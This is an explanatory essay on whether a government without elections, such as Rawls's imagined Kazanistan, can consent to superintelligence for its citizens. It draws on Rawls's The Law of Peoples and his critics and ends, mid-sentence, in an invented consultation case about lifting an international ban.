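# Can a state without elections consent to superintelligence for its citizens? Rawls's decent peoples and their critics

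## The question, and the ideas needed to ask it

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence open letter launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful new technologies. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build the technology safely and be able to control it, and once there is "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people soon signed. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

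The statement's preamble, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, uses the word "superintelligence" for AI that would be far better than any person at "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it more loosely, as AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. The stricter definition fits the signatories' fears better, because humans might still be better at the few tasks needed to control an AI that met only the looser one.

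The condition about the public has had less attention than the one about safety, and two descriptions of the letter leave it out. Bloomberg's report, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), opened by describing a ban "until that technology can be deployed safely". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told the institute that it was "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

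Critics complained that the letter was vague. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that any real plan for carrying it out "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping everyone everywhere would take a global body with enormous power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour is far easier to restrict. Tegmark has a point about bans, but it does not apply well to a condition for *lifting* one. Campaigners against child labour did not promise to stop once the public accepted it, so they never had to say how to tell when that had happened. The 2025 signatories did make such a promise, but the letter contains no test for public acceptance.

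It is unclear whether the buy-in that counts is that of the country where the developers work, of every country, or of humanity as a whole. It is also unclear whether anyone would show it by opinion poll, referendum, a vote in parliament or a minister's signature. The letter's backers described what they wanted in different terms. In Hardin's announcement, Bengio asks for the public to have "a much stronger say", Hardin faults the companies for going ahead without "broad public consent", and Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, complains that no developer has been "asking humanity if this is OK". The institute's evidence was a poll of Americans.

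Buy-in, a say and consent are different things. Buy-in is an attitude, and good advertising can produce it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, remembered hearing at the company that it needed to "sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities) or people would not let AGI be built. A say is influence over a decision, and a person can have a say and still lose. Consent is an act that changes what others may rightly do to the person who gives it, as when a patient's signature allows a surgeon to operate.

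### Countries without free elections

The gap in the letter is widest for countries without free elections. China is the obvious case, because it is a leading developer of AI and its citizens cannot vote their government out. Some prominent Chinese scientists signed the Statement, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, as Asia Business Daily reported in *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. They signed as individuals. If only elected governments can speak for a public, nobody can speak for well over a billion people in China, and "strong public buy-in" either excludes them or is never achieved. But if any government can speak for its public, a dictator can give buy-in on behalf of people he has never asked.

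Governments are taking positions on AI for their populations. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed leaders' calls for action at that September's UN General Assembly. That week, a group of 22 countries, with Finland and Norway at its head, declared that humans must keep control of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Both decisions affect people who had no direct part in them.

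A government consents to superintelligence when it builds the system itself, allows someone else to build it, or agrees that other governments may lift a prohibition on it. A government that knows a company on its territory is building superintelligence, and could stop it, has allowed it. In all three cases, one body decides and everyone under it lives with the result. Can a government without elections make such a decision for its citizens, so that the decision is in some real sense theirs? This question about political authority is much older than AI. John Rawls gave one of the most careful accounts of why governments without elections may deserve respect.

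### John Rawls and justice as fairness

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American philosopher who taught at Harvard for more than thirty years. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he set out justice as fairness, an account of how free citizens with equal basic rights should arrange their shared institutions. It has two principles. The first gives every citizen the same basic liberties, including the right to vote and to hold public office. The second allows inequalities of income and wealth only if positions are open to all under fair conditions and the arrangement benefits the worst-off most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives an example of the second principle: an economy in which the poorest group averages 30,000 is better than one in which it averages 20,000, even though the richest group gets 150,000 in the first and 500,000 in the second. Because the first principle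 takes priority over the second, a liberal government could not take away its citizens' votes and compensate them with money, however large the sum.

Rawls defended these principles with a thought experiment called the original position, in which every citizen has a representative and the representatives must agree on the rules for their society. A "veil of ignorance" hides whom each one represents, including that citizen's race, sex, class, age and talents, so no representative can press for rules that favour people like that citizen, threaten the others or hold out for a better deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the representatives choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice in the philosophical tradition, and Rawls contends that his two principles are the most rational choice.

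Rawls intended this agreement to be imaginary. Most people cannot realistically leave the society they were born into, so he did not treat staying as consent to its institutions. He held that institutions are justified if people *would* agree to them under fair conditions. Similarly, he thought political power is used properly only if citizens could accept the essentials of the constitution as free and equal people. His theory was therefore not designed to show that a population has consented to a particular decision on a particular date.

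### Peoples, states and individuals

*The Law of Peoples* (Rawls 1999) applies the method to relations between societies. It describes a second original position, in which representatives of whole societies do not know the size of their territory or population, their natural resources or their relative strength. They agree on eight principles, most of them familiar from international law. Societies are independent and equal, keep their treaties, do not interfere in one another's affairs, fight only in self-defence and with restraint, honour human rights, and help those too badly off to govern themselves decently. Rawls imagines this agreement first among liberal societies and then among certain non-liberal ones, and he argues that both groups would choose the same principles.

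Rawls called the parties "peoples" rather than "states". International law had traditionally allowed states to go to war for their own interests and to treat their own populations as they liked, and he denied them both powers. A state, as he used the term, pursues power, wealth and prestige and is reasonable towards others only when that serves its interests. A people is an organised political society with a moral character. It has a government, its members share what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", and it will keep to fair terms with other peoples even when it could gain by breaking them. Rawls described its government as "the representative and effective agent of a people", responsible for the land, the environment and the size of the population. That phrase comes closer than most in the book to the idea that a government may decide for its citizens, though Rawls wrote it in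 a passage about borders.

Several philosophers, including Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, wanted a single original position that represents all human beings as individuals, which would presumably give everyone the rights of a citizen in a liberal democracy. Rawls objected that this assumes from the start that only liberal democracies are acceptable. Foreign policy should then push every other society in that direction, with sanctions if necessary. He wanted to find out first whether some non-liberal societies could be acceptable as they were. His critics reply that this tolerance sacrifices the interests of the people who live in those societies, and the dispute matters a good deal for whether their governments can consent on their behalf.

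In the book, Rawls was working out the foreign policy of a reasonably just liberal people, and he stated that he was not prescribing principles of justice for anyone else. He considered the view from non-liberal societies to check that this policy would look reasonable to them too. He wrote nothing about AI. The closest passage is a short one on nuclear weapons, where he argued that liberal and decent peoples have no reason to fight one another and so could easily ban these weapons, but would need to keep some while aggressive states remained. This reasoning applies only partly to superintelligence, which a peaceful country might still want for profit, medicine or science.

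### Five kinds of society

Rawls sorted societies into five kinds.

| Kind of society | What marks it out | How others should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal people | A constitutional democracy whose citizens control the government through elections | As an equal |
| Decent people | Not liberal, but peaceful; it honours basic human rights and gives its members a substantial part in political decisions | As an equal |
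| Outlaw state | It wages war for its own advantage or violates human rights at home | Without toleration: pressure, sanctions, force in grave cases |
| Burdened society | It is not aggressive, but lacks the traditions, skills or resources to be well governed | With help, until it can manage its own affairs |
| Benevolent absolutism | It honours human rights but gives its members no meaningful role in political decisions | It may defend itself, but it is not a full member |

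Rawls called liberal and decent peoples together "well-ordered". He described one kind of decent people in detail, the decent hierarchical people, which consults its members through their groups. It does this through what he called a decent consultation hierarchy, a family of representative bodies through which the rulers hear each group before they decide. His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country. Whether any existing state fits the description is a question of evidence that Rawls's categories do not settle.

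The most important boundary here is between a decent people and a benevolent absolutism. Rawls was not quite consistent about the second, writing in one place that it honours human rights and in another that it honours most of them. If it honours all of them, the two could be equally peaceful and treat their inhabitants equally well, and differ only in that a decent people consults its inhabitants. Rawls would still admit only the decent people to full membership. So if a government without elections can ever consent for its citizens, that will have to be mainly because it consults them.

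### Standing, authority and consent

Three ideas are easy to confuse. Standing is a society's claim that other societies should respect it as an equal and not sanction or coerce it. Authority is a government's power to place real duties on its members, rather than just frighten them into obedience. A government consents on its citizens' behalf when its agreement counts as theirs.

Suppose the oldest families in a block of flats form its committee. Nobody elected them, but they consult every household before they decide anything. The committee has standing, which means that the next building's committee should deal with it as an equal and should not cut off the block's water until it holds a vote. It also has authority, which means that when it sets quiet hours, a resident who plays the drums at midnight does wrong, even if there is no fine. Now a builder offers to replace the foundations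 while everyone is at home, using a method that could make the flats far more valuable or bring the whole block down. The committee consults every household and signs. Have the residents consented?

It would be odd to conclude that a state without elections can consent to superintelligence for its citizens simply because other peoples must not interfere with it, or because its citizens ought to obey its ordinary laws. Rawls's argument is chiefly about how peoples treat one another, which he insisted is a separate matter from how they treat their own members.

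### Two answers

One answer is that genuine consultation is enough. If a government keeps the peace, honours basic human rights, hears every group in its society and answers their objections, its decision is the people's decision, reached by their own methods. Other countries should then treat its agreement to superintelligence as they would a democracy's. Demanding a vote first would imply that only liberal ways of deciding are legitimate, and so show the contempt for other societies that Rawls wanted liberal governments to avoid.

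The rival answer is that consent requires democratic authorization, meaning permission given by citizens with equal votes, either directly or through people they elect and can remove. Someone who holds this view can accept nearly everything Rawls says, including that Kazanistan deserves respect, that its laws bind its members, and that foreign governments have no right to punish it. But they would deny that its rulers can gain their subjects' consent by consulting them before deciding, because the subjects never had the power to refuse.

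Defenders of consultation and defenders of elections disagree about what makes a decision somebody's own. Defenders of consultation ask whether people had a hearing through the groups they belong to, and whether the rulers owed them reasons. They have to explain what the residents' objections were worth if the committee could hear them all and sign anyway. Defenders of elections ask whether each person had an equal share in the power to say no. They have to explain how a tenant who voted against the new foundations, and lost by one vote, has consented to them.

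## How a society without elections earns standing

People who disagree about whether consultation can amount to consent may still agree that Kazanistan deserves respect from its neighbours. Rawls did not think every society without elections deserves it, and much of his book explains how such a society earns it. He calls what liberal peoples owe to decent ones "toleration", which has two parts (p. 59 of the 1999 Harvard edition). Liberal peoples must not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make a decent people change its ways. They must also recognise it as an equal member in good standing of the Society of Peoples, his name for all the peoples that follow the same principles in their dealings with one another. In return, a decent people owes the others an explanation of its conduct in terms they share.

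### The two criteria

Rawls sets out the criteria for a decent hierarchical people on pages 64 to 67. The first is that the society has no aggressive aims and pursues its interests through trade, diplomacy and other peaceful means. An official religion may shape its government, and the society may seek influence abroad, but only in ways that respect other societies' independence and their civil and religious liberties. Rawls contrasts such a society with the leading European states during the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

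The other criterion concerns the legal system and has three parts. The law must secure human rights for every member of the society. It must also place genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory, so that people can see them as part of a "common good idea of justice", a shared view of what everyone is due under the law. Finally, judges and other officials must have a sincere and not unreasonable belief that this idea guides the law.

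Slavery shows, by contrast, what Rawls means by genuine duties. Slaves work because their owners will hurt them if they stop, so a slave economy runs on commands, without cooperation. Members of a decent society know right from wrong as their society understands it, and they do not experience the law as mere force. Their society regards them as responsible members of groups, with duties that come with membership, rather than as liberal citizens with equal basic rights. Rawls borrowed much of this from the legal philosopher Philip Soper, who held that law differs from coercive commands because it creates moral obligations. Rawls used Soper's idea as a test of decency rather than a definition of law because he did not want to argue that the American South before the Civil War had no legal system.

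Officials could easily pass a test that asked only whether they sincerely believe the law serves everyone, since people can come to believe almost anything about a system that pays them. Rawls therefore adds two checks. The belief is unreasonable if the state systematically violates human rights, and officials must show good faith by defending the law publicly in the courts.

Rawls lists and explains these criteria rather than deducing them from a definition of decency. He leaves readers to judge whether a society that meets them is acceptable. He conjectures that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society would accept it, but he offers no proof to readers who disagree.

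### A short list of human rights

On page 65 Rawls names four human rights. The right to life includes the means of subsistence as well as security. The right to liberty covers freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought. The other two are the right to personal property and the right to formal equality, which means that the law treats similar cases similarly. In a footnote on page 80 Rawls accepts Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, subject to questions of interpretation, along with the conventions against genocide and apartheid. He regards Article 1, which declares all human beings free and equal in dignity and rights, as a liberal aspiration.

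Rawls's list of human rights does not include a right to vote. Formal equality does not supply one, because it requires only that similar cases be treated similarly. A law that reserves the highest offices for Muslims meets that requirement as long as officials apply it to all non-Muslims alike. Liberty of conscience need not be equal either. One religion may dominate the government and bar other believers from certain positions, provided that it persecutes nobody and everyone can worship without fear. Because of this inequality, Rawls requires a decent society to let people emigrate and to help them do so. He concedes on page 74 that they may find no country willing to take them in, but replies that the right to marry also depends on finding somebody willing.

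Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, points out that Rawls's list of human rights also omits Articles 19 and 20, on expression, assembly and association, although much of the case for respecting decent peoples depends on their members' freedom to dissent. Rawls does require the government to hear and answer dissent, but he treats this as a feature of decent institutions, not as a human right. A regime could therefore honour every right on the list while ignoring dissent.

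Rawls keeps the list short because of the three roles he gives human rights on page 80. A society must honour them to be decent. If it does, other peoples have no justification for forceful intervention, which for him includes diplomatic and economic sanctions as well as military force. Human rights also limit how far peoples may differ from one another and still be acceptable. Every right on the list is therefore a possible ground for sanctions or, in grave cases, war. Adding the right to vote would have given outsiders a reason to coerce every country without elections. Rawls argues that no society can be a system of cooperation without these rights, and he avoids basing them on God or on a theory of human nature, which some decent peoples might reject as Western.

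Some critics accept the short list of rights but argue that only elected governments reliably protect even these. Rawls allows in a footnote on page 75 that this may be true, and he writes on page 79 that if hierarchical regimes turn out always, or nearly always, to be oppressive, "the case for liberal democracy is made". He claims only that a decent society without elections is possible, and that other peoples should tolerate one if it exists. To use this argument, a real government has to show that it meets the criteria, not merely announce that it consults people.

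### Why liberal peoples should tolerate decent ones

Many liberals would reject this approach from the start. They reason that non-liberal societies fail to treat their members as free and equal, and are therefore always open to some kind of sanction. Rawls italicizes "therefore" on page 60 because he rejects that inference. He agrees that such societies are less than just, but argues that we can't know whether an injustice gives outsiders a right to impose sanctions until we have worked out the principles that should govern relations between peoples.

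Rawls's own reasons begin with self-respect. Peoples take pride in their history and achievements, and their members benefit from belonging to a culture and taking part in its public life. If liberal peoples refuse to respect a decent people, they may wound its members and cause lasting bitterness. Rawls thinks that only strong reasons could justify withholding respect, and that the usual ones do not apply. Liberal peoples cannot accuse a decent people of violating human rights, shutting its members out of politics or ignoring dissenters, because a society that did these things would not be decent.

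Rawls also expects decent societies to reform themselves. In Kazanistan, his imagined example, dissent led to important reforms in women's rights after judges agreed that the existing norms did not fit the society's own idea of the common good. Rawls believed that liberal democracy was superior to other forms of society. He argues that liberal peoples who share this belief should have the confidence to let others discover its advantages, and that others are more likely to do so when treated with respect (p. 62).

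Williams (2021), in *Beyond Democracy Promotion*, connects this to recent foreign policy. He cites Chris Lazarus, who found that Western governments cannot confidently claim to have caused lasting democratisation in the countries they targeted, and that their efforts provoked a backlash. Lazarus wanted these governments to promote a more participatory kind of democracy, but Williams would give up democracy promotion and make decency the baseline, building on each country's own institutions. The record he cites is a good argument against pressure but weaker evidence that respect brings reform any faster. Rawls's case does not depend on faster reform. The philosopher David Reidy, quoted in *Decent Peace, Stability and Justice* (Förster 2012), says liberal peoples must be ready to accept a world in which decent peoples choose to remain as they are.

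Defenders of Rawls disagree about why liberal peoples owe this toleration. Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, thinks that they owe respect to collective self-government. The members of a people make binding laws together, tax one another, may draft their young adults to fight, and take responsibility for their common future. They earn respect if every group has a voice, including dissenters and the worst-off, and if the rulers respond to what they hear. Their mistakes are then "theirs to make". Macedo rejects the explanation that the principles everyone shares must be thinner because the world contains more disagreement than any single country. He objects that this lets the mere fact of disagreement settle what justice requires, and that it suits authoritarian rulers such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, who defended his government by appealing to Asian values.

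Macedo's reading best supports the view that consultation can produce consent, because it makes a decent society's decisions its members' own. It also goes further than Rawls does. Rawls writes that a decent people should decide its future for itself, but he is protecting it from foreign control, and a people can be free of that while most of its members control very little. Within Kazanistan, he gives members a "substantial political role" and leaves the final decision to the rulers. Kreide (2002), in *John Rawls on International Justice*, finds it unclear what a substantial role could be in a country without free elections, and the answer depends on the details of the consultation.

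Reidy, whom Shang quotes at length, defends toleration with a historical comparison. If only societies with equal political rights were safe from coercion, then in the late nineteenth century England and the United States would have had no right against foreign sanctions aimed at winning women the vote. Most people would find that hard to accept. He argues that outsiders should respect the moral and political agency of the people who live under a system and can change it. But the example also shows that this respect settles little about consent. Someone can think that no foreign power should have coerced England in 1890 and still agree with the suffragists that Englishwomen had not consented to the laws Parliament made for them.

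Critics have also accused Rawls of inconsistency. In his earlier book *Political Liberalism*, he argued that a free society can unite behind a single religious or moral doctrine only if the state uses oppressive power. Critics such as Blain Neufeld and Simon Caney infer that Kazanistan, which has an official doctrine and religious minorities, must be oppressive by Rawls's own account. Maffettone, in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, replies that nobody can call a use of power oppressive without a standard of justice, and that these critics use the liberal one. They therefore assume the point in dispute, that every society should be liberal. This answers the charge of contradiction, but it would do less to persuade a dissenter in Kazanistan, who may hold the liberal standard herself and is not asking for foreign sanctions when she calls the law oppressive.

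### The second original position

Rawls tests the argument with his second original position, an imagined agreement between representatives of whole peoples, which he runs once for liberal peoples and again for decent ones. The parties consider only the eight principles and debate how to interpret them, whereas parties designing a single society compare rival theories of justice. Rawls excludes utilitarianism, the view that the best policy produces the greatest total benefit, because no people would accept hardship on the ground that other peoples gained more. He had no technology in mind, but the same reason would allow a people to refuse its share of the danger from a foreign superintelligence, however large the expected benefit to everyone else.

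Rawls argues on page 69 that the representatives of decent peoples would agree to the same eight principles, and that members of decent societies would endorse the agreement. A decent people does not wage aggressive war, so its representative respects the independence of other peoples and accepts an equal position among them as fair. Guided by the people's idea of the common good, the representative also protects their human rights, their good and their security. Decent peoples also value trade and accept that peoples should help one another in times of need.

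Kreide questions the need for two rounds. She argues that liberal peoples meeting alone would ask for more, including political rights and stronger protection for free speech. Maffettone answers that the parties in the liberal round already know that their own constitutions protect such rights. Writing them into an international agreement would give outsiders a say in how to interpret them. A democracy facing repeated terrorism, for example, might want to restrict speech supporting the terrorists, and its own citizens should make that decision. Liberal peoples thus have a reason to keep the principles few, apart from any wish to accommodate Kazanistan. This answer assumes that every liberal people lives up to its constitution, but outside protection is most useful to citizens whose government does not.

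Rawls argues that it is consistent to insist on equality between societies that do not treat their own members equally, because groups can be equals for some purposes whatever their internal arrangements. A government that wants advice on a policy may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, although only the Catholic Church is a hierarchy. Some universities choose their president by consulting recognised groups, and others by a vote that includes even undergraduates, but few people would think this difference alone should decide which of them gets a hearing.

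The comparison supports Rawls's conclusion about how outsiders should treat a group, but it is less helpful on what a group's leaders may do to its members. A student who dislikes how her university chooses its president can usually transfer, while emigrating is much harder. And no one would take the president's signature as the student's consent to a medical trial.

Rawls does not use an original position to justify the internal institutions of a decent society, because it is a liberal device that requires the parties to be equals (p. 70). The members of Kazanistan therefore have a representative in the agreement with other peoples, but none in an agreement about how their own rulers may govern them.

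### Why good treatment is not enough

Förster notes that Rawls mentions benevolent absolutisms only three times. Each time he calls them not well-ordered, and his only stated reason is that their members have no meaningful political role.

Rawls's two criteria on pages 64 to 67 do not clearly exclude an unelected king who keeps the peace, protects every human right on the list and employs judges who sincerely believe that the law serves everyone. Rawls rules him out on pages 71 and 72, where he explains the common good idea of justice more fully. A decent society must have bodies that look after the important interests of all its members, and its officials must answer objections. If they dismiss dissenters as incompetent, Rawls writes, the regime is paternalistic. An official who never listens to objections has little reason to believe that the law serves the people who might have made them.

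Rawls's discussion of war suggests a further reason to doubt that a benevolent absolutism can consent for its subjects. On pages 94 and 95 he argues that the civilians of an outlaw state are not responsible for its wars, because the state is not well-ordered and its leaders and officials brought the war about. A benevolent absolutism is peaceful, but it is not well-ordered either, so by the same reasoning its ruler's decisions are his own and not his subjects'. Förster argues that the leaders of well-ordered societies may speak for their members abroad because those members take part in political decisions. Rawls does say on page 96 that only the leaders and officials of well-ordered peoples can speak for the whole people, though he is discussing who should announce a country's aims in a war. If the reasoning holds, a benevolent ruler who approved building superintelligence and shared its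 benefits generously would have acted for his subjects' good but not in their name.

A society without elections earns protection from force by being peaceful and honouring human rights, and it earns a claim to equal respect by also consulting its people. A benevolent absolutism, which does not consult its people, may still defend itself against invasion, as Rawls says on page 92. Honouring all the human rights on his list also protects it from sanctions and forceful intervention, but it is not recognised as an equal. Thomas Pogge, in *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice*, points out that Rawls gives representation in the international original position only to well-ordered peoples, so the subjects of a benevolent absolutism have no representative there.

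This category may have few real members. Förster looked for actual states that come close to decency and found that those that fell short did so because of their human rights records. She concluded that a regime that protects basic rights but allows no political participation is unlikely to exist.

### What standing gives a society

Rawls says that a decent hierarchical society is less just than a liberal one because it does not treat its members as free and equal citizens (p. 83). He still holds that its institutions have features that deserve respect, and that liberal peoples should leave it alone for that reason, not only because they might make mistakes if they interfered.

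Rawls extends this respect beyond sanctions. On pages 84 and 85 he argues that a liberal government should not offer a decent people subsidies for becoming more liberal, since its foreign policy should not even appear coercive. Private citizens may raise money for that purpose, and a decent people may ask for a loan to reform itself. Rawls also permits official criticism, though Macedo reads him as forbidding it. He writes on page 84 that raising critical objections is "the right of liberal peoples" and consistent with a decent society's integrity.

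Standing therefore protects how a society governs itself, and it protects decent and liberal peoples equally. If Kazanistan began to build superintelligence, other peoples could not require it to hold elections before they dealt with it as an equal. They could still press it to stop, in any way they could rightly press a democracy doing the same.

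## The consultation procedure, step by step

The case for letting a government without elections speak for its citizens depends on how it consults them, which Rawls describes on pages 71 to 78. People take part as members of groups, bodies representing those groups speak to the rulers, and the rulers decide and give their reasons.

### Kazanistan

Rawls illustrates the procedure with Kazanistan, an imaginary country that reserves its highest political and judicial offices for Muslims. People of other faiths, some descended from immigrants and others from people Kazanistan conquered long ago, keep most other civic rights. They may also hold high command in the armed forces, a policy the government adopted to strengthen their loyalty. The rulers believe that people naturally want to be loyal to the country of their birth and will remain loyal unless it treats them unfairly, and the minorities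 have supported the government in times of danger. The rulers have never tried to build an empire, partly because the country's theologians interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral duty.

Rawls writes on page 78 that something like Kazanistan is the best we can realistically hope for. He invented the country in March 1998, during the final revisions of his book. *The Kazanistan Papers* (Idris 2020) traces the idea through Rawls's archive and describes how the country changed between drafts.

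### Groups instead of single citizens

Rawls mentions associations, corporations and estates among the groups in a decent hierarchical society. Corporations here are bodies that organise a trade or profession, and estates are broad classes such as landowners or public officials. Everyone belongs to a group, and every group has a body that represents it.

Rawls suggests that such a society might defend this arrangement with an argument from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. When each citizen has one vote, the argument goes, people's interests tend to shrink to their private economic concerns and the bonds of community weaken, whereas people who vote as members of a group consider the broader interests of political life. Hegel wrote in his *Philosophy of Right* that when a society appoints deputies through its associations it "is not dispersed into atomic units". Marx copied out the paragraph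 containing this remark in 1843, in his *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, in order to attack it.

Hegel had in mind a real constitution with direct elections, which the King of Württemberg, a German state, proposed in 1815 and 1816. Hegel complained that it gave a vote to a man of twenty-five merely because his property brought in 200 guilders a year. He argued that age and property show nothing about a person's worth to the community, whereas holding an office or mastering a craft does. Yet Rawls adds that Hegel supported the King's liberal constitution against the conservative estates. Hegel is therefore an awkward authority for government by consultation, because he disliked direct voting in theory but preferred a constitution that included it to the actual estates of his day.

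The argument also depends on a claim about how people behave, for which Rawls offers no evidence. Members of a farmers' union might think about the whole country, or they might fight for farm subsidies harder than any single farmer could.

Representation by groups also limits how an individual can object. Rawls writes that when a woman disagrees with her group's leaders, her chance to object often comes when the group chooses its representatives. After that, the government hears from the group rather than from her. On page 88 he calls the consulted bodies "elected", so the people of Kazanistan may well vote, but only for the representatives who speak to the rulers. He does not explain how the rulers take office or how anyone could remove them.

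Rawls adds a provision for people whom their society has long oppressed, and women are his example. One way to make sure that the rulers take their claims seriously is to choose a majority of the members of the bodies that represent them from among those whose rights the society has violated. Without this rule, a council representing women could consist mostly of men.

### The six guidelines

On page 77 Rawls lists six guidelines, which Kazanistan satisfies "quite closely". In plain words, they are:

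1. The rulers consult every group.
2. Every member of the people belongs to a group, so that nobody goes unheard for lack of a category.
3. Each group has a body to represent it, and at least some members of that body come from the group and know and share its fundamental interests. A civil servant who has studied fishermen cannot be the fishermen's whole delegation.
4. The rulers make the final decision, but they must weigh the views and claims of each body. If called upon, judges and other officials must explain and justify what the rulers decided.
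5. The decision follows the country's special priorities, which are the goals it has set itself as a people. One of Kazanistan's is to be a decent and rational Muslim people that respects its religious minorities.
6. These priorities fit into an overall scheme of cooperation, and the government states explicitly the fair terms on which each group takes part.

Rawls claims that the first three guidelines ensure that the rulers take the fundamental interests of all groups into account. This claim is too strong, because a ruler could receive a well-chosen delegation from every group and ignore them all. Only the duty to weigh their claims forbids that, and Rawls says merely that consultation with each body "may influence the outcome".

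Rawls expects Kazanistan's non-Muslims to be less attached to some of its special priorities, but he conjectures that they will still understand them and regard them as significant. This difference is one reason the terms of cooperation have to be explicit. If Kazanistan paid for religious schools with a tax that fell mainly on Christian merchants, its government would have to say so and defend the arrangement as fair.

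The rulers may pursue the country's goals only as far as the consultation procedure allows (p. 71). This applies both to societies with what Rawls calls a common aim, which the society as a whole tries to achieve for itself or its members, and to those that, like Kazanistan, have special priorities instead. In economic terms, the procedure is a constraint. The rulers must first discard every option that would require them to skip a step, and then choose whichever remaining option serves the country's goals best. Even a forecast that superintelligence would make Kazanistan ten times richer would not justify leaving anybody out. Rawls thinks this restraint distinguishes a just or decent society from others.

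### The duty to reply

Anyone can read the rulers' answer to a claim, though nobody can observe them weighing it. In Kazanistan the consulted bodies meet in assemblies, where their representatives raise objections and members of the government must respond. Rawls says a proper response must address the merits of the objection and explain how the government can reasonably reconcile the policy with the society's common good idea of justice and still impose duties on everyone, including the objectors.

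Officials may not dismiss dissenters as incompetent, and dissenters do not have to accept the answer they receive. They may protest again if they explain why they are still dissatisfied, and the government then owes them "a further and fuller reply". Neither side can therefore simply repeat what it said in the previous round.

Rawls sets no limit on the number of rounds, and he does not say whether the rulers must wait for the exchange to end before they act. The timing matters little for a law on inheritance, because the rulers can still change it next year if they hear a better argument. If they let someone start building a dangerous machine, a fuller reply may come too late to help the people who asked for it.

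Dissent must also stay "within the basic framework of the common good idea of justice", though Rawls does not say who decides whether it does. A farmer who argues that a policy will harm the country's children is clearly within that framework. A Christian who argues that the state should have no official religion may be outside it, and so may a student who wants the whole country to vote on the question.

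Shang explains how a government could use such limits to make consultation worthless. It censors the press and prosecutes a few critics for threatening national security, breaking protest rules or evading taxes. A few cases are enough to frighten everyone else, so the remaining dissent is mild and the rulers can present it as proof that people are content.

Shang calls regimes that do this while honouring the rights on Rawls's list "delinquent states". To distinguish them from decent peoples, Shang would require every decent people to protect political expression, peaceful assembly, and the freedom to form associations and independent parties. Shang accepts that governments cannot be held to a very high standard of responsiveness, since liberal democracies often answer their critics badly too. The clearest signs of failure are restrictions on these freedoms and a government that does not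 respond to large, repeated demonstrations. Requiring these freedoms would make consultation much harder to fake, but it would also make Kazanistan a rather strange country, where people could found political parties without a national election to contest.

### How consultation goes wrong

Rawls recognised that consultation can be a sham. In a footnote on page 72, he observes that discussions of Islamic political institutions often mention consultation, but that the caliph, the ruler of the Muslim community, often used it to obtain a commitment of loyalty from his subjects, and sometimes to find out how strong the opposition was. Such a ruler could consult every group through bodies made up of its own members and listen carefully. If the farmers objected to a policy, he could use that information to decide how many soldiers to send to their provinces, while a decent ruler would have a reason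 to reconsider the policy. An outsider who watched only the meetings could not tell the two rulers apart.

The other danger is corruption. Rawls writes on page 75 that a decent government is viable as long as its rulers do not favour the rich or enjoy power for its own sake. The bodies can object to corrupt rulers and demand reasons from them, but no one in his account can dismiss the rulers. Shang concludes that genuine decent societies will be rare, because they depend so heavily on their rulers' integrity.

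Rawls thought that societies like Kazanistan had precedents, and his footnotes give two examples. The Ottoman Empire tolerated Jews and Christians, and its rulers even invited them to Constantinople. Many Islamic countries also once understood jihad in a spiritual sense. These examples support his claim that a Muslim state can be tolerant and peaceful, but neither concerns consultation. His remark about caliphs does concern consultation, but it counts against him. Other writers have looked for real cases. In *Decent Democratic Centralism*, Angle (2005) asks whether a reformed version of China's official system could meet Rawls's standard.

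El Amine (2021), in *Political Liberalism, Western History, and the Conjectural Non-West*, argues that decent societies are impossible on Rawls's own account. Rawls starts with institutions and history when he discusses Western countries, but with Islamic beliefs when he imagines Kazanistan. Yet he also assumes that Kazanistan has several religions, a modern state and a place in the international system of states, the same features he uses to explain why Western societies became liberal. By that reasoning, Kazanistan should have become liberal too.

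Rawls could accept some of this, since he hoped that decent societies would grow more liberal in their own time. Kazanistan would then represent a stage a country might pass through. El Amine's argument is a bigger problem for a government that has consulted its people for generations without ever sharing power with them. If the pressures she describes are real, something must have held them back, and the suppression Shang describes is an obvious candidate.

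### An invented case: lifting a ban on superintelligence

The following case and its numbers are fictional. An international ban on superintelligence is in force, and other countries ask Kazanistan to agree to lift it. Kazanistan has ten million people and seven consulted bodies. For simplicity, each person belongs to only one group, and children belong to a parent's group.

| Group | People | Its body's answer |
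|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 3.1 million | No |
| Factory workers | 2.0 million | No |
| Pensioners and homemakers | 1.8 million | Yes |
| Public servants and soldiers | 1.3 million | Yes |
| Merchants | 0.7 million | Yes |
| Christians | 0.6 million | No |
| Hill people | 0.5 million | Yes |

The rulers send all seven bodies the proposal and the government's risk report, and give them six months to respond. This satisfies the first three guidelines, because every group is heard, each person belongs to a group, and each body includes people who share the life of those they represent. The merchants expect new business, and the pensioners hope for better medicine. The factory workers are afraid of losing their jobs. The Christians fear that the government will use the technology to watch them. The farmers worry that nobody will be able to stop the system if it behaves in ways its builders did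 not intend.

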